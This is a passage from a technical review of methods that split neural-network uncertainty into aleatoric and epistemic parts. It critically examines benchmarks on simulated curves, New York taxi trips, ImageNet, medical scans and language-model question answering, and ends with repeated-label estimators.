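The estimated data variance at any single input is rough, because a variance computed from 20 independent draws is typically off by about a third. Step 4 also counts some procedural variance as data variance, because an average of 10 networks still contains a tenth of the variance between seeds, so the total is more reliable than its division into data and procedural variance.

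Jürgens and colleagues warn against treating the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty. The distribution depends on the network's architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so two groups that train different networks on the same problem will get different reference distributions. Its spread also does not include the bias. A Bayesian posterior can be wider than the reference distribution without being wrong, as in the example of the halved average.

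### A curve that is hard on one side and noisy on the other

Jiménez and colleagues adapted their simulated problem from Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, who designed it to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. The inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

y = sin( 1 / (5(x + 0.16)³) ) + noise, where the noise has variance x⁴.

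Near x = 1, the noise is large, but the curve is smooth and there are plenty of data. Near x = 0, there is almost no noise, but the curve oscillates rapidly and data are scarce. The curve completes about six full waves between x = 0 and x = 0.1, whereas over the right half it only slopes down from 0.64 to 0.13. The inputs come from a beta distribution that puts only about 3% of them below 0.1, so a training set of 100 points has about three points to cover the six waves, and a set of 500 has about fifteen.

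No method could recover the curve from so few points, and a network that can't fit the waves will tend to predict a fairly flat line through them. A flat line at zero has an average squared error of about 0.5 there. By the formula for the best noise variance, the network should then predict a noise variance of about 0.5. The true noise variance at x = 0.1 is 0.0001, so nearly all of the predicted variance would come from the network's own error.

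Jiménez and colleagues trained eight methods on 50, 100 and 500 points. On the left, every method with a low epistemic estimate overstated the noise. As the training set grew, the deep ensemble's noise estimates improved on the right but stayed too high on the left, where its epistemic estimate fell. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a low epistemic estimate is no reason to trust the aleatoric estimate, contrary to a claim they say is common in the literature.

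The experiment supports that conclusion, since one clear failure is enough to refute a general rule. But it can't show that the problem persists with plentiful data, because it uses at most about fifteen points for six waves, and a network with four layers of 100 units could probably learn the curve from many thousands. It also doesn't show how often real problems have a region like this one, which was deliberately made difficult.

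The original simulation also contains some evidence on the other side, because variation in the network's predictions evidently located the difficult region near x = 0, even though the raw size of that variation would not have been a reliable measure of the error there. Rossellini and colleagues wanted intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time, and standard methods fell far short of this near x = 0. They widened the intervals in proportion to how much the network's predictions had changed during training, and used held-out data to set the overall amount of widening. Over 150 repeats, the intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes across the whole range. Their curve had even more waves near zero, and their network overfitted instead of flattening out, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

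### What the eight methods reported

Four of the eight methods are the deep ensemble, the bootstrapped ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. The other four are variational inference, which, like the Laplace approximation, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior; Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle; the Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with a prior on functions instead of weights; and deep evidential regression, the evidential method for numerical outcomes.

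Jiménez and colleagues report each method's epistemic estimate, bias and noise error, averaged over the test inputs, from five runs. The noise error is the absolute distance between the aleatoric estimate and the true noise, and the bias is the absolute distance between the average prediction and the true mean. The bias is in the units of the outcome, while the epistemic estimate is a variance in squared units, so the bias has to be squared before the two can be compared. If the bias varies across inputs, squaring its average gives a lower figure than averaging its squares. For example, biases of 0 and 0.2 average 0.1, which squares to 0.01, but their squares average 0.02. The squared biases in this table are therefore lower bounds on the average squared bias.

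| Method | Epistemic (100 points) | Epistemic (500) | Squared bias (100) | Squared bias (500) | Noise error (100) | Noise error (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.239 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
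| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.308 | 0.152 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.751 | 0.967 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.122 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 7.870 | 1.936 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.800 | 0.187 |

With 100 training points, the deep ensemble has an epistemic estimate of 0.007 and an average bias of 0.147. The squared bias is at least 0.022, three times the epistemic estimate. With 500 points, the estimate is 0.004 and the bias is 0.100, so the squared bias of 0.010 is two and a half times the estimate. Jiménez and colleagues write that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate, and this still holds when the bias is squared to put both in the same units. At 100 points, the bias is larger for six of the eight methods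 before squaring and for five after.

The ensemble's estimate is also well below the variance of the reference distribution, by a factor of about six at 100 points and three at 500. The averages can't be used to tell whether the missing variance matters more than the missing bias. In the reference row, the variance is 0.041 and the squared bias is at least 0.007, but most of the bias is probably at the left end. If a tenth of the inputs had all of it, in equal amounts, the average squared bias would be ten times the figure in the table, which is more than the variance.

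Jiménez and colleagues attribute the ensemble's low estimate to the data variance it omits, and they found the estimate much closer to the procedural part of the reference variance alone. But this can't be the whole explanation. They also found that the procedural part was the larger part of the reference variance at almost every point. If that holds for the averages at 100 points, the procedural variance is more than 0.020, while the ensemble's estimate was 0.007. Differences in training may explain some of the remaining gap, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500.

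The bias figures have a similar problem. Averaging over seeds doesn't change the expected prediction, so an ensemble should have the same bias as the networks in it. Yet at 100 points, the deep ensemble's bias is 0.147 and the reference distribution's is 0.084. Either the networks were trained differently, or five runs were too few to average out the variation between datasets, in which case some of the bias in the table is really variance.

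### Overestimates in the same table

Some methods overestimate the variance. At 100 points, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimate is about 50 times the reference variance and the Laplace estimate is about 100 times. At 500 points, they are still roughly 30 and 40 times the reference variance. Variational inference starts at about twice the reference variance and ends below it. Every method omits the bias term, but some add enough spurious variance to hide the omission.

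The settings may explain much of this. The Laplace approximation needs a value for the noise in the outcomes, and a larger value makes the posterior wider because each observation then counts for less. Jiménez and colleagues set it to 2, although the printed formula never gives a noise variance above 1. In a later experiment on taxi trips they set it to 0.1, and the Laplace estimate was close to the reference variance. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo they drew only 200 samples, in very small steps, which may not be enough to explore the posterior of a network with tens of thousands of weights. They report tuning every method's settings but not what they tuned them for. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an exact Bayesian posterior would behave.

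The table is also weaker evidence of inflated noise estimates than the plots are, because its noise error is an absolute distance and doesn't distinguish estimates that are too high from those that are too low. The deep ensemble's average noise estimate rose from 0.87 at 100 points to 0.99 at 500, while its noise error fell from 0.235 to 0.122. If the ensemble had overstated the noise everywhere, its error should have risen too. It probably understated the noise in places at 100 points, as flexible networks do when they fit their training data too closely. Only evidential regression's noise error grew with more data, from 0.751 to 0.967.

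The noise in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues probably didn't follow the printed formula, so comparisons between rows of the table are safer than comparisons with the formula. For inputs drawn as they describe, a noise variance of x⁴ averages about 0.44, but the reference networks' average noise estimate at 500 points is 1.04. The noise error in the same row is only 0.076, which is too small for bias to explain the gap.

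### Taxi trips in New York

The 2025 version of the paper relied on the simulated curve. For the ICML version, Jiménez and colleagues changed the title and treated estimation bias separately, whereas the earlier text had listed only four sources of epistemic uncertainty. They also derived the inflated noise estimate mathematically. In 2025 they had only offered as a plausible explanation that observations scattered evenly around a wrong mean look like noise. The new abstract ends by warning that people should use these estimates in high-stakes decisions only if they understand the limitations. They kept the synthetic table and added a much larger experiment on real data.

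That experiment uses records of New York taxi trips from 2016 to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration from 14 input variables. There are about 1.2 million trips from before June for training and 230,000 later ones for testing. The training set is large enough to imitate fresh datasets without a formula to generate them, so Jiménez and colleagues divided it into 100 disjoint subsets of about 12,000 trips. They trained a network on each subset with each of five seeds, 500 networks in total.

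The reported gaps between the reference distribution and each of the seven tested methods imply a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 is procedural and 0.0033 comes from the data.

| Method | Epistemic estimate | Estimate ÷ total reference variance | Average noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.0083 | 0.64 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.0082 | 0.64 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0106 | 0.82 | 0.128 |
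| Variational inference | 0.0055 | 0.43 | 1.886 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.0137 | 1.06 | 0.175 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0636 | 4.9 | 1.033 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.1148 | 8.9 | 0.232 |

The deep ensemble behaved as the theory predicts. Its estimate was 86% of the procedural variance but only 64% of the total. Four of the seven methods underestimated the total and three overestimated it.

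The bootstrapped ensemble's result is harder to explain. Each member trained on a different sample containing 60% of the data, so their disagreement should include some data variance, yet the ensemble's estimate was no higher than the deep ensemble's, either here or on the simulated curve. One possible reason is that there was little data variance. The averages in step 4 are over only five seeds here, so a fifth of the procedural variance, about 0.0019 and more than half of the 0.0033, would end up in the data part unless Jiménez and colleagues corrected for it.

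The paper's text says that the ensemble underestimates the reference variance for about 80% of the test trips, but the caption of the matching scatter plot implies about 70%. The caption states that 30% of points lie below the diagonal. Because the reference variance is on the vertical axis, those points are trips for which the ensemble's estimate is too high. The difference between 70% and 80% is unexplained.

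The shortfall has little effect on the margin of error. The noise variance is about 0.122, roughly ten times the epistemic part, so adding the missing 0.0046 would widen the margin by less than 2%. The shortfall matters more to someone who uses the epistemic estimate on its own, for example to decide which trips to collect more data about.

### The taxi "true noise" is an estimate

The claim about noise is harder to test on real taxi trips, because their true noise is unknown. Jiménez and colleagues trained five networks on all 1.2 million trips and used the average variance those networks predicted as a substitute for the true noise. They then compared this average with the noise estimates of methods trained on 1% of the data.

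On average, the deep ensemble's noise estimate differed from this substitute by only 0.0004 on a base of 0.122. So the experiment shows no sign of inflated noise in the ensemble's average, even though the ensemble had a hundredth of the data. Variational inference and the Gaussian process overstated the noise by factors of about 15 and 8, but errors that large point to a poor fit rather than the subtle mislabelling at issue. When Jiménez and colleagues divided the test trips by bias, however, the gap between the estimated and substitute noise was larger where the model was more biased, as they had predicted.

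The near-perfect agreement could mean that 12,000 trips are enough to estimate the noise well, or that the large and the small networks make the same mistake. The noise estimates from the five networks that supply the "truth" also include the squared error of those networks' means. More data will shrink the part of that error due to the finite sample, but not any part due to the architecture or training method. For the same reason, the bias in this experiment is an estimate. Because all the test trips are later than the training trips, a change in traffic after May would affect every network but show up in neither the reference variance nor the substitute noise.

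*How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?* (2024), which builds test datasets from satellite-style and aerial images, runs into the same difficulty. It simulates noise in an image, for instance by adding random variation to the pixels, and works out how much the output varies as a result. The paper points out that this isolates aleatoric uncertainty only if a true physical model connects the image to the output, and that a trained network is not such a model. For outlining buildings, it has to use a network anyway, and relies on the belief that the network's epistemic uncertainty is small because the network is well trained.

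## Measurements on trained networks and language models

Real data come without known probabilities, so researchers check whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates vary separately, whether the aleatoric estimate is high where people disagree, and whether the epistemic estimate is high on unfamiliar inputs. Most scores are rank correlations, which compare the order of two lists, or AUROC values. In a test of error detection, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both scores depend only on order, so dividing every epistemic estimate by 100 would change neither.

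### Estimates that rise and fall together

Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) reported encouraging early results in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They compared ensembles with three methods that add randomness to a single network, using regression problems and FER+, a collection of face photographs with emotion labels. Ensembles separated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty best.

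Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a much larger test and concluded that none of the existing approaches separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. They reimplemented 19 methods for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and applied the entropy split to the 12 that produce a second-order distribution. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of them. Another family of formulas gave similar results.

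Some of this correlation must come from the data, because ImageNet contains fewer examples of the ambiguous kinds of image, so a network also has more epistemic uncertainty about them. To estimate this part, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with the entropy of the labels that several people gave each image, and the correlation was at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's confidence and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

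The correlation of 0.45 may be too low, because labels from a few people are a noisy measure of ambiguity. If people are equally likely to give an image either of two labels, five people will still all agree one time in sixteen, and the measured entropy will be zero. Such noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that correlation is the wrong test altogether. If the two true uncertainties go together in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must go together too. They present this as a theorem, but it needs strong links, because correlation fades along a chain. Suppose each estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with the uncertainty it is meant to measure, and the two true uncertainties have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The correlation between the estimates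 could still be as low as 0.22. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that a split has failed, although two numbers that rank images in nearly the same order give a user little more than one number would.

### Changing one uncertainty at a time

de Jong and colleagues tried to change each kind of uncertainty separately. In one experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. More data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric estimate alone. In the other, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic estimate alone. They then computed how closely each estimate followed the model's error rate.

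A test should check that an epistemic estimate rises with less data but not with noisier labels, and that an aleatoric estimate rises with noisier labels but not with less data. Total uncertainty would rise in both cases, so it would pass any test that checks only whether an estimate responds to its own cause.

Their overall score is the average distance from the ideal correlations, so 0 is perfect. They tested four methods on photographs, pictures of clothing, measurements of wine and recordings of brain signals. The methods' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.46 with the entropy split, and between 0.51 and 0.73 with an alternative that puts a normal distribution on the network's raw outputs. The aleatoric estimate almost always responded to its own cause, and so did the epistemic estimate under the entropy split. But the estimates also responded to changes that should not have affected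 them.

An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better. This table gives the correlation between each estimate and the error rate, ignoring its sign.

| What changed | Aleatoric estimate (ideal) | Epistemic estimate (ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shuffled labels | 0.999 (1) | 0.015 (0) |
| Size of the training set | 0.947 (0) | 0.974 (1) |

The epistemic estimate behaved as de Jong and colleagues wanted, but the aleatoric estimate changed almost as closely with the amount of data as with the noise. Their result complicates the conclusion of Mucsányi and colleagues, who found only that the two estimates were correlated.

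Whether the aleatoric estimate rises or falls as the training set grows seems to depend on how the network is trained. In De Jong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments it usually rose, whereas it had fallen in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments. Training time is a likely reason, because De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller datasets to avoid underfitting. A network that fits a small dataset very closely tends to become overconfident, which lowers the entropy of its predictions.

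The ideal of 0 for shuffled labels is questionable because a model learns less from noisy outcomes than from clean ones. For example, the average of ten observations has a variance of 0.1 if the noise variance is 1, and 0.4 if the noise variance is 4. True epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise at least somewhat with the noise, and an estimate that stays flat could be too insensitive. The experiments also measure averages over whole datasets, so a good score does not guarantee that the split is right for an individual image, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge.

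### Epistemic estimates that shrink

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on medical images in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*. Their team overlaps with the one that mapped the values a small ensemble can't reach. The networks outlined lung nodules in CT slices, tumours in MRI scans of the nose and throat, and parts of the optic nerve in photographs of the eye. Four or five specialists had outlined each image.

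In theory, each task calls for a different measure. The aleatoric estimate should predict where specialists disagree, the epistemic estimate should detect images that come from another camera or have artificial distortions, and total uncertainty should give the best-calibrated confidence. The recommended measure beat the alternative for most combinations and tasks. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and an ensemble of ordinary networks did remarkably well against more elaborate designs. These results are some of the better evidence that the split has practical value.

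However, the epistemic estimates were on average less than a fifth of the aleatoric estimate in every combination that had a separate epistemic method. Total uncertainty was therefore almost the same as the aleatoric estimate. Christensen and colleagues tried multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding the two, but this didn't help.

Christensen and colleagues connect these small values to *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) and *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* by Andreas Kirsch (2025), which report that epistemic estimates vanish as networks grow. Kirsch suggests that a large network may behave like an average of smaller ones. Suppose the predictions of 100 small networks for one input have a variance of 1. If the networks are put into ten random groups of ten and each group is averaged, the variance among the ten averages will be about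 0.1. If large networks behave like these groups, the variance among their predictions will also be about a tenth of that among small networks, even with the same training data. Kirsch proposes extracting independent smaller networks from a trained large one and measuring how much they disagree, which Christensen and colleagues suggest adding to their tests.

Part of the drop would be real, since a network that averages internally varies less from seed to seed. But the averaging doesn't reduce variation across training sets, which an ordinary ensemble doesn't measure. Agreement between large networks is therefore poor evidence that they had enough data.

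Shared pretraining can also make ensemble members agree. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were much smaller than in ensembles trained from scratch. The overall score worsened from 0.332 to 0.545. Both estimates followed the error rate closely in both experiments. Mucsányi and colleagues also started from pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may account for some of the correlation they measured.

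### Comparing the noise estimate with human disagreement

When several people label the same image, their disagreement is a rough substitute for the true probabilities. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares eight pretrained classifiers with such labels on FER+ and on CIFAR-10H, a relabelled part of CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and measuring disagreement between models improved it only modestly. Mucsányi and colleagues obtained 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all their methods on ImageNet. Because the human labels are noisy, even a perfect estimate would score below 1, by an unknown amount.

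How well predicted uncertainty matches human disagreement can also depend on what people disagree about. In *Beyond Boundary Noise*, Ma (2026) studied lung CT scans, on which radiologists sometimes disagree about whether a nodule is present. Ma trained four types of network with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and tested them on scans from a separate source. The entropy maps followed small differences in how radiologists drew a nodule's edge, but carried too little information about whether a nodule was present, which is usually more important for the patient.

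Ma then trained a small additional output on the networks' internal features to predict this disagreement. This output predicted it much better than any score built from entropy did. The features already contained the information, but the networks discarded it when turning features into outlines.

Nodule size may be part of the reason. A whole-scan score combines the entropy of many small regions, and a large, obvious nodule has a longer uncertain edge than a small, doubtful one. Christensen and colleagues, who used the same collection of lung scans as Ma, noticed that average uncertainty tends to rise with the size of the outlined area. In their tests of unfamiliar images, they corrected for this by dividing by the length of the border. They compared uncertainty with human disagreement pixel by pixel, and their results across tasks were mostly favourable. Scoring pixels and scoring patients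 can evidently lead to different conclusions about similar methods.

*A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that two observers disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels in photographs of the retina, and that 91.7% of the disputed pixels lay within a two-pixel-wide band around the boundaries. Mutual information, the epistemic estimate, predicted this disagreement fairly well (AUROC 0.81 under Monte Carlo dropout), although theory would assign disagreement between experts to the aleatoric part. Within the disputed pixels, every estimator was close to chance, which is unsurprising if the choice of which observer counts as correct is arbitrary there.

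Human disagreement is also an imperfect standard. Annotators make careless mistakes, and they may know things that aren't in the network's input. A low correlation could therefore come from problems with the labels or with the estimates.

### A pair of estimates that tracked different things

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately instead of splitting one number into two. Their text classifier, CREDENCE, first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "the service was good", then uses them to predict the label. Five small prediction modules share one frozen language encoder. The lowest and highest of their five probabilities form a credal set, and the variance of all five is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained on examples on which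 annotators disagreed, gives the aleatoric estimate.

The table compares the smallest version of CREDENCE with a deep ensemble of five models. The scores are rank correlations between the epistemic estimate and the model's errors, and between the aleatoric estimate and the annotators' disagreement.

| Dataset | Epistemic and errors: ensemble | Epistemic and errors: CREDENCE | Aleatoric and disagreement: ensemble | Aleatoric and disagreement: CREDENCE |
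|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.201 | 0.251 | 0.345 | 0.742 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.183 |
| HateXplain (toxic posts) | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.267 | 0.412 |

CREDENCE did better in every comparison, but its accuracy was two to three percentage points lower. The gain in the aleatoric columns is harder to interpret, because CREDENCE trained on annotator disagreement and the ensemble did not. The gain shows that disagreement is predictable from the text, as Ma showed for scans, but not that a formula applied to a second-order distribution could detect that disagreement.

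The 0.742 score may also partly reflect whether a review mentions a topic, which is easy to learn and isn't disagreement. For restaurant reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues measure ambiguity by the share of annotators who answered "unknown", and 52.2% of all the annotations are "unknown". If a review never mentions the noise level, for example, every annotator may sensibly choose that answer.

Mukherjee and colleagues say that their two estimates cannot collapse into a single score because they come from different parameters. Separate parameters make a collapse less likely, but both estimates start from the same encoder, and the design doesn't prevent them from ranking texts in the same order. The case for a real separation therefore depends on the measurements, which are favourable. However, the epistemic estimate's correlation with errors is at most 0.25 in the table, so it still misses most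 of what makes the model wrong.

### Finding errors and unfamiliar inputs

Many applied studies judge an uncertainty estimate by whether it flags a model's mistakes. This is useful, but it barely tests the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because all the estimates tend to be higher where a task is harder. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), networks outlined brain tumours, and the three estimates were almost equally good at finding the networks' errors. Average precision was 0.83 with the aleatoric estimate, 0.82 with total uncertainty and 0.81 with the epistemic estimate, each about five times the score for flagging at random.

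Differences that do appear are easy to misread. *GRC-ProbNet* (2026) compares uncertainty maps with error maps on heart scans. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, total uncertainty scored 0.521, the aleatoric estimate 0.510 and the epistemic estimate 0.408. The paper suggests that the errors come mainly from inherent ambiguity in the data. They could equally come from bias, which can also end up in the aleatoric estimate. Comparing maps can't separate these explanations, and the distinction matters because a better model could reduce the bias but not the ambiguity.

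Detecting unfamiliar inputs seems to be a more direct test of the epistemic estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with artificial distortions that cut accuracy by 27%. The best detector was the Mahalanobis score, which doesn't use a second-order distribution or split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. However, it was also the only method trained on distortions of exactly that severity, and its advantage vanished when they raised the severity by one level.

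Methods with a second-order distribution often detected distorted images best with a summary of that distribution other than disagreement. The strongest was a shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers. When Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy split's estimates instead of the best available summary, the shallow ensemble did no better than an ordinary network. A method can therefore detect unfamiliar images without measuring epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

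An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also be the correct Bayesian answer given the model's assumptions and still fail a detection test completely. The earlier model estimates one mean from ten observations, with a posterior variance of 0.05. It assumes that the mean is the same for every input, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0.05 even for an input unlike any it has seen. Grünefeld and colleagues avoided detection tests for a similar reason and compared their estimates with samples from the posterior on small simulated problems.

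The best method also changed with the task. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network at predicting which answers were wrong. Two evidential methods did considerably better, even though their second-order distributions have the weakest theoretical support. Their advantage disappeared when the test also counted accuracy, because they made more mistakes.

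### Language models and questions with several answers

If a question has exactly one right answer, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Any variation in a language model's answers must then be epistemic, so even a crude measure of total uncertainty works as an epistemic estimate. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to estimate when a question has several valid answers. For example, a model that has learned all four prime numbers below ten may give each one a quarter of the time when asked for one. Its answers have the same entropy, 1.39 nats, as those of a model that guesses uniformly among four candidates.

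Tomov and colleagues (2025) tested existing estimators under this kind of ambiguity. Grünefeld and colleagues, citing this work, report that performance fell to nearly random once the aleatoric uncertainty was more than trivial. Good scores on questions with single answers may therefore be weak evidence that an estimator can distinguish ambiguity from ignorance.

Deep ensembles of large language models are too expensive for most users, so Grünefeld and colleagues derive both estimates from one trained model. They approximate how much a predicted probability would change if the weights moved slightly:

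variance of the prediction ≈ gᵀ Σ g,

where g is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights and Σ describes how uncertain the weights are. Estimating Σ would require the training data, which developers rarely release, so they replace it with the identity matrix. The epistemic estimate is then the squared length of g. If there were only two weights and the gradient were (3, 4), it would be 25. The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for its answer.

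On the simulated problems, the epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.99 with the posterior's epistemic uncertainty. In question answering, a combination of the two estimates predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, whose questions have competing plausible answers. This was the highest AUROC of the methods compared. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the same combination was near chance.

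These estimates are algebraically linked. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the network's raw score, so the epistemic estimate contains the square of the aleatoric estimate as a factor. Both approach zero as the model becomes certain, even if it is wrong. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix also discards its overall scale. Losing the scale does not change the ranking of answers by epistemic estimate, but it makes any sum of the two parts depend on an arbitrary constant.

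In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) applied the same approximation to the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. They recorded the estimates at every step for five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They then trained a simple classifier on 30 summary features, such as how steeply uncertainty fell, to predict whether the final answer would be right. On school-level word problems, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81, and it could reach about 0.80 from the first 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) alone. On logic puzzles, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80.

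Features from either of the two aleatoric measures alone reached 0.78, and epistemic features did slightly worse. The features are therefore useful, particularly for stopping an attempt early when it is likely to fail. Swapping the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" would not change these results, because the classifier learns from examples which features accompany wrong answers.

A model's uncertainty can help detect its reading errors without helping detect conflicts between medical tests. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) describes language models that extracted the degree of narrowing in each blood vessel from reports of two kinds of heart scan. Uncertainty was high for 62.7% of the vessels that a model misread and 48.5% of those it read correctly. The two scans disagreed about whether a vessel was obstructed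 in 476 of 1,641 cases. Uncertainty was high for 43.7% of these vessels and 46.3% of the others, so it did not help identify disagreements. Adding an uncertainty measure to a baseline predictor of disagreement raised its AUROC only from 0.618 to 0.625, which was not statistically significant. A model's uncertainty can be low when a report is clearly worded, even if another scan contradicts the report.

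## What repeated labels and held-out errors can recover

An error that every ensemble member shares does not affect their disagreement, but it affects how well they predict new data. Error on held-out examples includes both noise and excess risk. Repeated outcomes at the same input measure the noise alone, and subtracting it from the held-out error leaves the excess risk, including the bias.

### Two outcomes at the same input

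Suppose someone measures the outcome twice at the same input and gets y₁ and y₂, each equal to the true mean f plus independent noise with variance σ². The true mean cancels in the difference y₁ − y₂, so the squared difference averages 2σ². Half the squared difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, and model errors can't inflate it because it doesn't use a model's predictions.

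In the earlier regression example, every ensemble member predicted a mean 0.3 too high at inputs where the true noise variance was 0.01. The ensemble reported a noise variance of 0.10 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0. Pairs of outcomes at those inputs would give a noise variance of 0.01, and the squared error on held-out data would average 0.10. The difference of 0.09 is the squared bias (0.3²), which the ensemble counted as noise.

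The single product (y₁ − μ)(y₂ − μ), where μ is the predicted mean, gives the same answer. It averages (f − μ)² because the two noise terms are independent of each other and of the prediction. In the example, it averages 0.09.

Pairs of repeated labels measure the average noise over many similar inputs much better than the noise at one input. If the noise is normal, the estimate from one pair has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the noise variance. With 200 pairs, the standard error falls to about 10% of the noise variance. The repeats must also be independent. If a gauge always reads a particular part 0.2 too high, both readings contain that error, and it cancels in their difference.

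### Ambiguous scans and unrecognised ones

The same formula works for a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0. Half the squared difference between the two labels is 0.5 when they differ and 0 when they match. If the true probability of "yes" is θ, the average is θ(1 − θ), which is the aleatoric part of the variance split.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why a second label matters, using the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives 50% to a large set of scans. In one scenario, every scan is ambiguous. In the other, half the scans clearly show that the bone needs a cast and half clearly show that it doesn't, but the model can't tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both scenarios, so no analysis of those labels can distinguish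 the two scenarios.

We can tell the two scenarios apart by getting a second doctor's independent opinion on each scan. The two doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. The product of the 50% prediction's errors on the two labels is 0.25 when the doctors agree and −0.25 when they disagree, so it averages 0 for ambiguous scans and 0.25 for clear ones. With 100 scans, the standard error of that average is at most 0.025, a tenth of the difference between the two scenarios.

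### Predicting pairs of answers

Users usually want an estimate for each input as well as an average. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict two independent answers to the same question, with one answer given as input when it predicts the other. If the network already predicts the true probabilities, the extra input doesn't help, because the answers are independent. If it doesn't, the extra input can improve its prediction.

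The size of the change gives an epistemic estimate:

variance = p(yes) × [p(yes, after seeing a "yes") − p(yes)].

For the ambiguous scans, the estimate is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the clear scans, a "yes" from one doctor guarantees a "yes" from the other, so the estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This equals the squared difference between the prediction of 0.5 and the true probability, which is 0 or 1.

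Johnson and colleagues prove that the match holds whenever the network's predictions for pairs are calibrated. The estimated variance then equals the average squared error of the network's probabilities, including any bias. It therefore limits how often large errors occur. Among inputs with an estimated variance of 0.002, for example, the true probability lies within 0.2 of the prediction at least 95% of the time.

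The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, where each image has at least 50 human labels, so the share of labels given to each class can stand in for its true probability. A harder version of the test added classes and scrambled the images' central pixels. A good method's reported variance should match its actual squared error.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported (harder version) | Actual (harder version) |
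|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-preserving network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

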